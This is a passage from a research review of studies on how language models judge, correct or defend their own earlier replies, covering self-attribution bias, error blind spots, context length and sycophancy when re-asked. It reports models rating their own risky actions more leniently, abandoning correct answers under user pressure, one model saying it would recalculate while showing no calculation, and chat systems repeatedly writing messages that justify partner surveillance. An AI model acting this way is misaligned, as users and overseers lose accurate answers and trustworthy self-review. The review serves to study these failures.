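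A few individual ratings changed drastically. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of disclosing a confidential document 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new context, but 0 when the disclosure appeared as the model's own action. Reversals in the other direction were 5 to 10 times rarer.

### Telling the model who wrote the text

Khullar and colleagues also tried to produce the effect just by telling the model who had written the insecure patches. They kept the patches in a user turn and said that the model had written them, said that another model had, or didn't mention an author. Each model's average ratings typically differed by no more than half a point across these conditions.

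This finding doesn't necessarily conflict with the experiment in which Gemma stopped favoring an answer after learning that another model had supplied it, because the two experiments test different things. Khullar and colleagues tried to create a sense of authorship for text in a user turn, whereas Kumaran and colleagues tried to remove it from an answer the model would otherwise treat as its own. A statement about who wrote the text may be enough to remove a sense of authorship but not to create one. The models and tasks also differ, so the comparison can't show whether this explains the different results.

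Telling a model "you wrote this summary" in a new session probably won't recreate the pressure of the original conversation. An investigator who wants to recreate it has to put the summary in an assistant turn.

More reasoning did not reliably reduce the bias either. When the researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4 different amounts of hidden reasoning before it rated the risk of code, the bias weakened with longer reasoning in only some cases. They suggest that the conversation had become less on-policy in these cases, because it no longer contained the reasoning behind the original work.

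### Errors in the middle of a reply

Tsui found a larger effect by asking models to continue a reply that already contained an error. The average blind spot was 64.5%, which is the relative drop in accuracy when the error is in the model's own turn instead of the user's, not the share of errors missed. On trivial questions such as "What is the answer of 1 + 1?", Claude Sonnet 4 reached the right answer 99.7% of the time when the error was in the user's turn and 42.7% when it was in its own, so its blind spot was 1 − (0.427 ÷ 0.997), or about 57%.

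Across the trivial questions and two sets of mathematics problems, the blind spot averaged 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Tsui could test only a few closed models because most don't let a user write the beginning of their reply.

Adding "Wait" after the error removed most of the gap. The table shows how often, on average, the 14 open models reached the right answer.

| Where the error appears | Trivial questions | School maths problems | Harder maths problems |
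|---|---|---|---|
| The model's unfinished reply | 49.9% | 18.3% | 20.0% |
| The model's unfinished reply, followed by "Wait" | 95.7% | 79.6% | 50.4% |
| The user turn | 91.0% | 88.1% | 62.0% |

"But" and "However" also helped, though less. On average, "Wait" reduced the blind spot by 89.3%.

"Wait" also hints that the answer is wrong, and in these tests it always was. On about half of the trivial questions, such as which of two numbers is smaller, a model could get the right answer just by switching. Switching can't explain the gains on the maths problems, where the model has to work out the correct number. But the blind spot measure covers only flawed answers, so we can't tell from it how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a correct one.

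Reasoning models had little or no blind spot. A version of Llama 70B trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning did slightly better on school maths problems when the error was in its own turn (91.6%) than when it was in the user's (88.9%). After an error, these models often write a word like "Wait" without being prompted.

This is compatible with the finding that extra reasoning did not make Claude Sonnet 4 a fairer judge of its own code. A model can notice an error during a calculation and correct it before finishing, but a model rating a finished patch is judging work it has already submitted. Reasoning may therefore do more to prevent errors while the model is writing a reply than to make it critical of the reply afterwards.

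Tsui's comparison also can't separate the effect of attributing an error to the model from the effect of placing it in an unfinished reply. An error in the assistant turn has both features, while an error in the user turn comes before a new reply. This matters for re-asks within a conversation, where the error is in the model's own turn but the model starts a new reply to address it.

### How one answer affects a different question

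A re-ask often doesn't repeat the first question. A user who first asked for a summary may now ask about the figures. In *Written Once, Read Differently*, Armstrong (2026) studied how an answer to one question affects the answer to another in 22 open models.

Each conversation contains two yes/no questions about the same subject, such as "Is chess a sport?" and "Is chess mainly a hobby?" Armstrong wrote either "Yes" or "No" into the model's turn as its first answer, then measured how likely the model was to answer yes to the second question. The two versions differ only in that word, so any difference in that likelihood must come from it.

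Armstrong calls the change the coupling and measures it in log-odds:

coupling = log-odds of "Yes" after a first "Yes" − log-odds of "Yes" after a first "No"

The log-odds of a probability *p* is ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)). If a first "Yes" gives a 73% chance of a second "Yes" and a first "No" gives a 50% chance, the coupling is about 1. The coupling is negative when a first "Yes" makes a second "Yes" less likely.

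Across 3,600 pairs of questions, the first answer shifted the probability of a second "Yes" by an average of 6 to 22 percentage points in 21 of the models. In Qwen3-0.6B, one of the smallest, it shifted the probability by 71 points.

To find out how this happens, Armstrong compared the model's hidden states just after "Yes" and just after "No". The difference between them is a direction in the model's internal space, which Armstrong calls the commitment direction. Questions with more similar directions tended to have more positive coupling. Much of this direction was common to all topics. When Armstrong removed the common part from the layers where later words pick up the first answer, at most 17% of the coupling remained, compared with at least 75% when a random direction was removed instead.

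A single internal signal accounts for most of the effect in every model, though "commitment" may be too strong a word for it. In two Qwen3 models, removing the signal reversed more than a third of the answers even when each question was asked on its own, with no earlier answer to commit to. The signal therefore also includes a general leaning toward yes or no.

Small and large models used the signal differently. In the smallest models, ten attention heads (components that move information between words) could reproduce the whole effect. In models with 70 billion parameters or more, the ten most important heads accounted for only 28% to 40% of it. An explanation based on a few components in a small model may therefore not hold for a large one.

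A first "Yes" also often made a second "Yes" less likely. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it made a second "Yes" more likely in only 19% of pairs. The meaning of the questions can explain some of these negative effects, since someone who says that chess is a sport may well deny that it is mainly a hobby, but it can't explain all of them. When Armstrong told one Qwen3 model to answer as a helpful assistant instead of as a survey respondent, the share of pairs with a positive effect rose from 12% to 81% on the same questions.

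An investigator therefore can't assume that an earlier answer will push the reply to a different question toward agreement. The result may depend on the model, or even on its standing instructions. Armstrong inserted the first answers instead of having the models generate them, and the questions were short and often a matter of opinion, so the effect may differ in size after a summary the model actually wrote.

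### Why do models stand by their answers?

Copying is the weakest of these explanations. Gemma corrected most of the planted wrong answers, and an earlier "Yes" often makes a model more likely to say "No" to another question. Khullar and colleagues also had models rate every option in a multiple-choice question, choose one and rate all the options again. The models raised their ratings of the option they had chosen, which is hard to explain as simply repeating earlier text. Copying may still contribute when a model is unsure and the earlier text contains a short answer.

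Kumaran and colleagues suggest that the model treats its visible answer as a proxy for the evidence that led to it. People do something similar. In an experiment that Kumaran and colleagues cite, participants first decided which way a field of dots was moving and then estimated the exact direction, and their decisions biased their estimates. Someone who can't recall why they chose an answer may reasonably assume they had a good reason.

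But a model has much less reason to do this. It can still read the question and work out the answer again, and Gemma's first reply contained no working that could have been lost. Another model's answer would be better evidence because it comes from a separate attempt, but Gemma gave no measurable weight to a visible first answer when that answer was attributed to another model. So if Gemma does treat its own answer as evidence, it isn't weighing that evidence sensibly.

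This explanation may be more plausible for longer work. A summary that includes the 95 million total could make it look as if someone has already checked the report, even if the model only copied the number.

Training may also teach models not to contradict themselves. Khullar and colleagues suggest that training a model to behave as a coherent agent can distort its judgment of its own work. Tsui's evidence supports a related idea, that a model trained on polished replies sees few cases in which an assistant makes an error and then fixes it. In five widely used collections of example conversations, the typical example contains no words such as "Wait" or "However" that might introduce a correction. In two large collections of text from reasoning models, the typical example contains 30 such words in one and 170 in the other.

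Tsui then trained Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples of reasoning that included corrections, and the blind spot fell by 76.0%. When the error was in the model's own turn, its accuracy on school maths problems rose from 1.9% to 36.3%, even though fewer than 2% of the examples were about maths. This is good evidence that training can teach a model to correct itself, but weaker evidence about what caused the problem, since a remedy can work without reversing the cause.

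A separate experiment suggests that the assistant turn matters. Tsui calculated the average difference in hidden states between an error in the model's turn and the same error in the user's turn, then shifted the model's state toward the user version. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on school maths problems rose from 1.9% to 31.4%, while a random shift of the same size raised it only to 2.8%. When the shift was strongest, the model sometimes wrote the marker that opens a new assistant turn before correcting the error, as though the earlier text had come from the user. The word "Wait" barely moved the hidden states in this direction, so it must work in some other way.

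Conversational training can't be the only source of the effect, because Armstrong also found it in three base models, which have not been trained to act as assistants. In these models, a first "Yes" made a second "Yes" more likely in 63% to 93% of pairs, compared with 44% to 52% in the matched models with instruction training. Base models may pick up some consistency from the ordinary documents they learn from, which seldom contradict themselves from one line to the next. The lower figures after instruction training don't mean that the models became less coherent, because answering "Yes" to one question and "No" to a different one can be coherent.

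Together, the experiments suggest a mixture of causes. A model learns to treat text in the assistant turn differently, it responds most strongly to text it wrote itself, and its training may contain few examples of an assistant retracting an earlier statement.

### When the model passed over a user's error

Nearly all of this evidence concerns answers the model gave or work it produced, rather than cases where it said nothing about a user's error. Gemma always had a stated choice, the rated patches and actions were all presented as the model's own in the biased formats, and Tsui's and Armstrong's models always had an explicit answer in their turn. None of these experiments compares a first reply that repeats a user's error with one that doesn't mention it.

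In the annual report example, the model repeated the wrong total in its summary, and the experiments give good reason to expect some resistance to flagging it. If the summary had covered only the company's products and staff, the model would have made no claim about the total. It could then say that the figures don't add up without retracting anything, though it would still reveal its earlier omission.

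It also matters whether the second question is about the model's own work or the user's document. When asked "Is your summary correct?", the model has to judge its own work, as in the experiments on code. When asked "Are the figures in this report correct?", it has to judge a document in the user's turn, where the models Tsui tested corrected errors much more readily. But those models were seeing the error for the first time, so the results don't show how they would respond after a first reply that didn't mention it.

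Consistency pressure is therefore likely to be stronger when the first reply repeats the error than when it omits it. An investigator who averages the two kinds of reply together could underestimate the pressure in the first case and overestimate it in the second, where there may be little or none.

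## Is it the length of the conversation or its contents that hides errors?

Both length and contents can hide errors, but in a conversation of two or three turns the contents probably matter more. The original request and the model's first reply make the input longer, which may make the model worse at finding an error anywhere in it. Even when they are short, they may also mislead the model, for example if the first reply is a summary that repeats an incorrect total.

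If extra text of any kind hides errors, the model should miss mistakes in a long annual report even in a new session, because both designs include the whole report. Padding the conversation with unrelated text should also do as much harm as the summary. If the summary's contents hide errors, the model should do better when someone changes what the summary says, even if its length stays the same. Researchers have tested versions of all these predictions, though mostly on tasks other than re-asking.

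### A whole paper or a single page

In *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, Son, Hong and colleagues (2025) built SPOT, a set of 83 scientific papers containing 91 errors that the papers' authors had acknowledged. The papers average about 13,000 tokens and 18 images. The researchers asked ten models to list every error in a paper and its location. The best model, OpenAI's o3, found 21.1% of the known errors (recall), and only 6.1% of the errors it reported matched a known one (precision).

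To see how much of the difficulty came from length, the researchers took 36 cases and gave five models from early 2025 only the page that contained the error. They left out errors that span several sections and mathematical proofs, which depend on notation and results from elsewhere in the paper.

| Model | Change in recall | Change in precision |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +13.5 points | +4.7 points |
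| o3 | +8.5 points | +3.7 points |
| Llama 4 Maverick | +2.2 points | +1.6 points |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (with reasoning) | +2.1 points | +2.2 points |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | −0.1 points | −0.4 points |

With 36 cases, o3's gain in recall means it found about three more errors, and Claude's means less than one more. Qwen2.5-VL's recall did not improve, and Son and colleagues conclude that it cannot find these errors, whatever the length of the input.

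Showing the model a single page also narrows the search, which could raise both scores even if length did no harm. If a model makes five complaints about whatever it reads, all five will probably miss the known error in a whole paper, but one may well hit it on a single page. The researchers chose the pages because they contained errors and didn't run the same test on sound pages, so we can't tell how much of the gain comes from better reading.

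Removing the figures helped one model and hurt two. In 48 cases where the text alone was enough to reveal the error, GPT-4.1's recall rose from 0.5% to 8.4%, but o3's fell from 34.6% to 25.7% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 13.7% to 6.9%. The two models that did worse were the ones that gained most from a single page. The figures seem to have helped them interpret the papers but distracted GPT-4.1.

Long papers can also produce false alarms. o3 objected that a chemistry paper gave 0.006–0.016 M as the best acid concentration but used 0.2 M in its experiments. The first figure was the concentration in the final mixture, and the second was the concentration before mixing. The paper mentioned the concentration in the final mixture only once, and o3 didn't connect the two figures.

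### Too much to read or too much to list

A model that reports few errors in a long document may have read it properly and then given a short answer. Domhan and Zhu (2025), in *Same evaluation, more tokens*, found evidence for this when they asked models to mark every error in machine translations. They presented the same translations in segments of a few sentences (103 tokens on average), as whole documents (507 tokens) and in groups of five documents (2,713 tokens). GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Sonnet all marked significantly fewer errors in a whole document than in its segments combined.

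Even the whole documents were short for these models, which can take in well over 100,000 tokens. The replies were short too. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 300 tokens when it marked a whole document, but about 1,000 in total when it marked the same document segment by segment. In a large sample of ordinary chats, 99% of replies were under 516 tokens, so a complete list of errors would have been unusually long for a chat model.

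Domhan and Zhu then gave the models the full document but asked about one sentence at a time. The number of errors the models marked became much more stable across the three lengths, especially for GPT-4o. On long documents, the marked errors also agreed better with those of human annotators. The models still had the whole text in their input, so they must have missed errors before mainly because they were asked about the whole document at once, not because it was long.

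For the annual report, "List every mistake in this report" is therefore a worse test of recognition than a question about the half-year sales figures. But the narrower question tells the model where to look, and it can miss whole kinds of error. Domhan and Zhu note that asking about one translated sentence at a time can't reveal that the translator left a sentence out.

Marking more errors isn't always an improvement either. *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (He, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 973 mostly Chinese financial documents. GPT-4o had inserted 4,123 errors into the documents, and financial experts had then checked those errors. In one comparison, the researchers gave models either the whole document or a series of short chunks, and asked about all 15 error types at once or one at a time. The table shows averages for five versions of small open models, with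 a few worked examples in each prompt.

| Question | Text provided | Known errors found | Reported errors that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| All types at once | Whole document | 28.5% | 36.9% |
| All types at once | Chunks | 38.0% | 14.6% |
| One type at a time | Whole document | 36.7% | 15.8% |
| One type at a time | Chunks | 29.4% | 32.2% |

When the prompt covered all error types at once, the models found more errors in chunks than in whole documents. When it covered one type at a time, they found fewer in chunks. With both prompts, whichever text length led the models to find more real errors also led them to report many more false ones. Splitting the documents therefore mostly changed how readily the models reported errors, and whether they reported more or fewer depended on the prompt. If the models had simply read short texts better, they should have found more real errors in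 chunks and reported fewer false ones with both prompts.

He and colleagues also report that scores fell as documents got longer. The F1 score, which combines recall and precision, dropped from 40.2% for documents of about 2,500 words to 16.7% for those of about 50,000. But these figures don't isolate the effect of length, because the kinds of document differed too. The short ones were mostly things like research reports and tender announcements, while the longest included company bylaws and bond prospectuses. A bylaw may be harder to check than a research report of the same length.

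The mistake in the annual report belongs to one of the hardest of the 15 types. In a May 2025 test, GPT-4o found only 22.2% of the calculation errors, such as a total that doesn't match its parts. The scoring was strict, because the model had to quote the right sentence and name the right type of error. Newer models do better overall. GPT-5 found half of all the errors in a smaller English set, and 57% of its reports were correct. Still, a developer who gets no objection to a wrong total in a new session shouldn't assume that the model detected the error but didn't report it.

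### Errors in the middle of a long text

The best evidence that length itself can hide errors comes from research on reward models, which score replies so that developers can train other models on the scores. For *Long-form RewardBench*, Huang, He and colleagues (2026) made two copies of each reply, which ranged from 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. They inserted false or harmful statements into one copy and similar but sound statements at the same points in the other. The reward model then had to pick the sound copy.

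The August 2024 version of GPT-4o was relatively accurate on replies of 1,000 to 2,000 tokens and generally got worse as replies got longer. The researchers inserted one false statement per 1,000 tokens, so the longest replies contained eight times as many as the shortest. GPT-4o did worse on the longest replies even though it had more chances to detect an error. It also did worse when the false statements were in the middle of a reply than when they were near the beginning or end.

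The other model tested was much smaller and produced only scores, not text. Its accuracy hardly changed with length, though it was better at detecting errors near the end. Length therefore doesn't affect every kind of model the same way.

Models often do worse at finding errors in the middle of a long text, but not always. He et al. divided their financial documents into three parts and concluded that errors in the middle were the hardest to find, which was true for six of their nine models. Qwen3-14B scored 22.7% at the beginning, 13.1% in the middle and 20.6% at the end. GPT-3.5-turbo, an old model, did best in the middle, scoring 11.1% there compared with 1.6% at the beginning and 3.6% at the end.

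Testing whether text of any kind does harm requires filler unrelated to the question. In *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness*, Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025) used the Wikipedia article on llamas. They asked five open models whether claims were true, giving them sentences of evidence surrounded by text from that article. The total length ranged from about 2,000 to 16,000 tokens, and the evidence appeared at 11 different points, from the beginning to the end.

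Accuracy generally fell as the filler grew, but not steadily. Both Qwen3 models did worst at 4,000 tokens and partly recovered at 8,000. The position of the evidence often mattered more than the amount of filler. On one of the three sets of claims, Qwen3-8B was right 79% to 80% of the time at every length when the evidence came first. When the evidence was halfway through, accuracy ranged from 55% at 4,000 tokens to 69% at 16,000.

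The same model judged 61% of these claims correctly without evidence and 81% with evidence but no filler. So 4,000 tokens of irrelevant text around the evidence made it less accurate than it was with no evidence. The larger Qwen3-32B was much more robust. With the evidence halfway through the text, its accuracy never dropped below 76%, compared with 64% for the claim alone.

The fact-checking task resembles a neutral question in a new session, because the model is asked to judge whether something is true. Filler might do more harm when the model has to notice an error without being asked to look for one. On the other hand, all the models in these comparisons of length came out in May 2025 or earlier, and newer models may be less sensitive to length.

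### The same length with more mistakes

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, separated length from contents more directly. They gave models a list of five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. In each turn, the user named a word, and the model had to add its number to a running total:

new total = previous total + number for the word

If the total is 12 and the next word has the value −5, the model should reply 7. The researchers counted a turn as correct if the model made the right change to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so an early slip didn't make every later turn count as an error.

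Almost all the models got the first turn right nearly every time, but they became less accurate as the conversation went on. The cause could be the conversation's growing length or the growing number of the model's own mistakes in it. To tell these apart, the researchers wrote the earlier replies themselves, chose what share of them would be wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. The history was equally long in each case, so any difference in accuracy had to come from the mistakes.

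Both the length of the conversation and its contents lowered accuracy. When every earlier reply was correct, the smaller models were still less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone had some effect. Accuracy at turn 100 fell further as the share of wrong earlier replies rose, an effect that Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning.

In this experiment, larger models mostly overcame the problem of conversation length but remained vulnerable to mistakes in the conversation. Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and the largest Qwen3 model, all answering without extended reasoning, were nearly perfect at turn 100 if the history was correct, but they still got worse as the history filled with mistakes.

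The researchers suggest that self-conditioning is a side effect of a useful ability. Models learn from examples in their input, so a few worked examples can improve their answers. A history of wrong totals is also a set of examples, and its most natural continuation is another wrong total. Bigger models are better at following patterns, including patterns of errors.

Reasoning removed the effect in models trained to reason. Qwen3 models in thinking mode were about as accurate at turn 100 when all the earlier answers were wrong as when none were. Two likely reasons are that training taught them to aim for a correct answer rather than one that fits the conversation so far, and that the history left out their reasoning from earlier turns, so they may have approached each turn afresh. The researchers read the reasoning and found that the models didn't refer back to their earlier answers.

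Other remedies worked less reliably. Asking models without this training to reason step by step left the effect in place, and telling them to verify their answers didn't fully remove it. Removing the earlier turns did help, and starting a new session does the same thing.

Thinking mode also shows that poor arithmetic explains little of this. In a separate test, GPT-5 added up 2,176 numbers in one reply and got the right total at least 80% of the time, so it can certainly check whether 40 and 45 make 95. If it lets the wrong total pass, it must have either skipped the sum or not mentioned the result.

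Self-conditioning makes models more likely to make new mistakes, which is different from failing to recognise an old one. The experiment also used a long history of near-identical turns, enough for a pattern to form. Its results therefore apply most directly to long sessions in which a model repeats one kind of task, such as checking a hundred invoices.

### Blanking out the earlier replies

In *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of earlier replies in more varied conversations, with tasks ranging from writing code to summarising documents. The models included the recent GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5. The user reveals the instructions over several turns, and models often do worse than when they get all the instructions at once, perhaps partly because they attempt an answer too early and then rely on it.

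The researchers took completed conversations and replaced every reply except the last with the word "Acknowledged". They left the user's messages unchanged and had the same model write the final reply again. Across 2,973 conversations, this raised the average score by 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the earlier replies did slightly more harm than good on average.

Replacing long replies with a single word also makes the conversation shorter. So in a subset of 264 conversations, the researchers repeated "Acknowledged" until each replacement had as many words as the original reply. The average gain was 0.068 with the long replacements and 0.069 with the short ones. Shortening the conversation therefore contributed almost nothing, and the gain came from removing what the replies said. The gain in this subset was more than twice that in the full set, so the comparison is better evidence about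 the cause of the effect than about its size.

The researchers also replaced one reply at a time and let the model rewrite everything after it. They did this for 237 conversations in which the model had done clearly worse than when it received all the instructions together. In 63.7% of these, at least one replacement improved the final result. On pass-or-fail tasks, at least one replacement turned a failure into a success in 48.4% of the conversations.

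These percentages may overstate how much a single reply matters. The researchers tried about six replacements per conversation. If each had a 15% chance of helping, the chance that at least one of six would help is 1 − 0.85⁶, or about 62%. All the conversations had also gone badly before any replacement, so a random change was more likely to help than to hurt. The share of replacements that made no difference, 57.6%, better indicates a typical reply's influence.

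The earlier study by Huang, Choshen and colleagues also fits a small average effect made up of many harmless replies and a few damaging ones. They found that a model's past replies can be unnecessary for answering the current request, and sometimes harmful. What they call context pollution probably comes from particular errors or assumptions that the model reuses, rather than building up evenly with every turn. If so, an investigator can't predict carryover by counting turns and has to look at what the first reply said.

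### When earlier text helps

Some errors are only visible in a longer text. Son and colleagues left proofs out of their single-page test for this reason, and He and colleagues planted contradictions between distant parts of a document, which a model can't detect if it is given one chunk at a time. If the annual report gave sales of $85 million on page 2 and $95 million on page 40, a model given only page 40 in a new session couldn't detect the contradiction.

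The original request can also matter. Suppose the user had written, "The total includes $10 million from a business we sold in July, which isn't in the half-year figures." The total of 95 million would then be correct. A model that reads the whole conversation could work this out, but in a new session it would probably flag the total wrongly. A new session can also miss an error. If the user asked for a report in euros and the document is in dollars, a model that sees only the document can't tell that the currency is wrong.

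Earlier replies can also contain useful work. In a long programming session, they may record which fixes have already failed, and a model without that record may repeat those fixes. Cases like this don't show up in the average from Li and colleagues' experiment, which combines conversations that improved when the earlier replies were left out with others that got worse or stayed the same.

Re-asking in a new session therefore makes the answer more independent of the earlier conversation, but the model also loses the information in it. This works well when the error is visible in the content alone, as in the annual report, where the two half-year figures and the total are all on the page. It is a poor choice when the investigator needs the conversation to decide whether something is an error, though she can then copy the relevant facts from the first exchange into the new session and leave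 out the model's reply.

### Conversations of two or three turns

A short conversation that ends in a re-ask is hardly longer than a new session. If the annual report is 10,000 tokens, the request for a summary, the three-sentence summary and the new question might add 150 more, making the conversation 1% to 2% longer than the new session. None of the studies of length suggests that such a small difference could hide an error, so length can't explain much of a gap between the two designs.

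The length of the document affects both designs about equally. The model may miss a wrong total in the middle of a long document both in a new session and in the original conversation. The two answers would then agree, and the investigator might conclude that the model can't recognise the error, when it could have found it on a single page. For long documents, she should therefore also test the relevant passage on its own, and do the same with a version of it that doesn't contain the error.

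Length is a more serious concern when the first exchange is long, as in the writing and programming sessions that Song describes. The flawed content may also end up in the middle of a long conversation, where many models perform worst.

The self-conditioning that Sinha and colleagues measured after 99 replies is also unlikely to be strong after only one, since one wrong reply is hardly a pattern. But Gemma kept more of its answers when it could see a single letter from its previous turn, and models rated their own code more leniently after one exchange. In a short conversation, these effects and the framing of the original request are more likely causes of a gap.

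Reasoning may not stop a conversation from hiding errors. It protected the Qwen3 models from a history of wrong totals, but it didn't reliably make Claude Sonnet 4 a fairer judge of its own work. A model can do a new sum without consulting its old answers, whereas a question about something it has already summarised encourages it to rely on its summary. A reasoning model may therefore find a wrong total easily if it adds up the figures again, but miss it if it uses the summary.

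Asking a third time may add to the problem. If the model answered the second request by saying that the figures are correct, the conversation already contains two wrong replies, and in the second the model explicitly confirmed the total instead of only copying it from the report.

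## Can asking twice in one conversation make a model give way?

Yes, a model may change its answer only because a second question about the same content suggests that the user was unhappy with the first reply. If the model in the annual report example now replies that the figures contain errors, it may have found the wrong total, or it may only be going along with the user's apparent suspicion. Re-asking in the same conversation can therefore make a model seem better at recognising errors than it is, as well as worse.

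Researchers use the term "sycophancy" for a model's tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy. In most of their experiments, the user says the answer is wrong or proposes another one, which puts more pressure on the model than simply asking again. The results are therefore closer to an upper limit on the effect of a neutral second question.

### The same argument from a user or side by side

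Kim and Khashabi compared how models respond to objections with how they judge answers side by side, and found that the effect of a counterargument depends heavily on where it appears. They gave eight models multiple-choice questions and paired each answer with a conflicting answer from another model. The tested model's own answer was right in about half of the pairs, and when it was wrong, the rival answer was always right. Each rival answer came with the other model's own reasoning, so none was designed to mislead.

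On average, the models adopted the rival answer 43.6% of the time when they judged the two side by side and 56.1% of the time when a user sent it as a follow-up. Some of the extra switches corrected wrong first answers, for which the average switching rate rose from 55.7% to 66.4%. But the rate rose slightly more when the first answer was right, from 31.1% to 45.2%. The follow-up made the models more willing to switch but no better at telling when they should. An investigator who tested only wrong answers would have seen an 11-point improvement and missed that the models also abandoned more right answers.

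The effect varied a lot between models. Llama 3.3 70B adopted 56.5% of the rival answers as a judge and 86.0% in conversation. GPT-4.1's rate rose from 26.5% to 36.2%, while GPT-4o mini's fell from 46.1% to 37.6%. All eight models date from 2025 or earlier.

### Objections before and after the first answer

Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues (2025), in *SycEval*, tested whether models give way more often when a user objects before they answer or after. They asked ChatGPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro questions in mathematics and medicine. The user objected either after the model's answer (an in-context rebuttal) or at the start of a new session, before asking the question (a preemptive rebuttal). On the mathematics questions, the models gave way to 61.75% of the preemptive rebuttals and 56.52% of the in-context ones. On the medical questions, the difference wasn't significant.

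This comparison doesn't show how re-asking in a new session differs from re-asking in the same conversation, because both kinds of rebuttal contain an objection and a fresh-context re-ask does not. The percentages also combine changes toward the right answer with changes away from it. According to *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), *SycEval*'s rebuttals always push away from the model's first answer. A model that started out wrong could therefore improve by giving way.

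Such comparisons can also mix different sets of questions. In the medical trials of *Why LLMs Give In* (2026), the researchers kept a multi-turn trial only if the model's first answer was correct, but in the single-turn trials they counted any wrong answer that matched the user's false claim. Some of those wrong answers may reflect a lack of knowledge rather than a change of mind.

*SycEval*'s objections also differ in wording between the two positions. Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026) noticed in *Are You Sure You're Sure?* that in the two mildest in-context rebuttals, the user only says that the model is wrong and asks if it is sure, while in the preemptive versions the user also names an alternative answer. They added an in-context rebuttal that names an answer and tested all three versions on small open models. The table shows the change, in percentage points, in the share of replies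 that matched the user's answer.

| Model and task | Effect of naming an answer | Effect of objecting first, with an answer named both times |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, multiple choice | +45.7 | −14.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, multiple choice | +48.9 | −33.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, multiple choice | +14.1 | +20.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, free-form answers | +26.8 | −14.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, free-form answers | +15.1 | +5.7 (not significant) |

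Whether the objection named an answer made a large difference in every case. Part of this may be mechanical, since a model that abandons option B can choose any of the other options if the objection doesn't name one. Once both objections named an answer, three of the five comparisons reversed, and the models gave way more often when the objection came after their own reply.

That reversal seems at odds with Gemma's behaviour. Gemma gave opposing advice too much weight, but followed it much less often when its own answer was visible. However, that advice came from another model, whereas in these tests a user rejects the answer outright. Seeing its first answer may help a model resist contrary information more than it helps the model resist an unhappy user.

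Newer models seem to give way less. *FIGS* (2026) repeated *SycEval*'s protocol with GPT-5.6 Luna on 400 questions. Even at the strongest level of objection, the sycophancy rate was only 23.2% with GPT-4o as the grader and 10.0% with a Gemini model. Both graders scored the same replies, so the measured rate depends on the choice of grader.

### Answers that change without any pressure

A model asked twice may change its answer even if nobody objects. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, built a protocol called SycoLens to separate these changes from the ones that pressure causes. Each test replays a fixed transcript that contains a question, the model's answer, one line from the user and a request to answer again. In the control, the researchers delete the user's line and leave every other character as it was. They then calculate

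effect of the line = share of answers changed with the line − share changed without it.

The control also asks twice in the same conversation, because the model answers a second time with its first answer in view. Huang and Zhang ran about 760,000 of these replays on eleven models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra. For each question, the model had to either give a moral verdict on a short story or follow two counters through many rounds of arithmetic and say whether one of them ended above or below a threshold.

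On long arithmetic problems, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed up to 26% of its answers in the control. If a study without a control found that 30% of such answers changed after an objection, the objection might account for only 4 of those percentage points. Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash changed at most 1.1% of their answers on the longest problems they attempted, although two independent attempts would have disagreed 27% to 41% of the time. Seeing the first answer removed almost all of the random variation, as it did with Gemma.

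The control matters most when the first answer is unusual for the model. For some moral questions, the researchers made the first answer a verdict that the model gave only occasionally. When asked again with no pressure, the models returned to their usual verdict about 42% of the time, compared with 79% if they had ignored the planted verdict and answered afresh. When the planted verdict came with a paragraph of reasons, the models returned to their usual one about 31% of the time.

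An investigator who re-asks a model only about errors it let pass will tend to pick cases where it did worse than usual. If a model catches wrong totals nine times out of ten, she re-asks about the reports where it missed the error, and it would probably flag many of those on a second attempt whatever she said. She could easily credit her sceptical follow-up with corrections that any second question would have produced.

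### Checking again or giving way

The arithmetic problems have right answers, so they show whether pressure leads a model to correct itself, and it did for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Without pressure, only 15% of the model's second replies contained visible calculations. Under four of the six polite objections and opinions that Huang and Zhang tried, the share rose to 70–91%, and most of the replies with calculations ended with the correct answer. When the user said "I don't think your answer is right," the model abandoned wrong answers 65 percentage points more often than right ones.

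Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly gave way to the user. When a user expressed a fairly confident opposing opinion and the model replied without visible calculations, it changed its answer 98% of the time. It also abandoned right answers more often than wrong ones. In one example, a counter's true value was 87. The model miscalculated it as 93 but correctly answered that it was below 93.5, and it kept this answer in the control. When the user said they were fairly confident that the value was larger, the model said it would recalculate carefully, showed no calculation and arrived at 94.

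Both models would count as sycophantic in a study that recorded only how often the answer changed. When they are asked again about flawed content, they differ in whether the reply identifies the error. A reply such as "The half-year figures add up to 85 million, not 95 million" is good evidence that the model can recognise the mistake. A vague reply such as "You're right, I apologise, some of the figures are inaccurate" isn't good evidence of this and doesn't count as flagging, because it doesn't specify the error.

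Sonnet 4.6 rarely recalculated until someone objected, so even its corrections are evidence of an ability that it hadn't used the first time.

### An admission that the user asked for

In *The Domestic Unprotected Zone*, Lyu, Estradé Albiol and Vergés Bosch (2026) asked six chat systems to write messages justifying digital abuse, such as tracking a partner's location. Whenever a system complied, the researchers criticised the message in the same conversation. The systems acknowledged the harm every time, in more than 6,500 cases.

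The researchers then sent the original requests again in new sessions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had complied with 54 of 1,600 requests, and on the same day it complied again with 52 of those 54. ChatGPT 5.2 complied again with 137 of its 142. A week later, Claude complied with all 54 and ChatGPT with 140 of its 142. The systems might seem to have recognised the harm in one session and lost that ability in the next.

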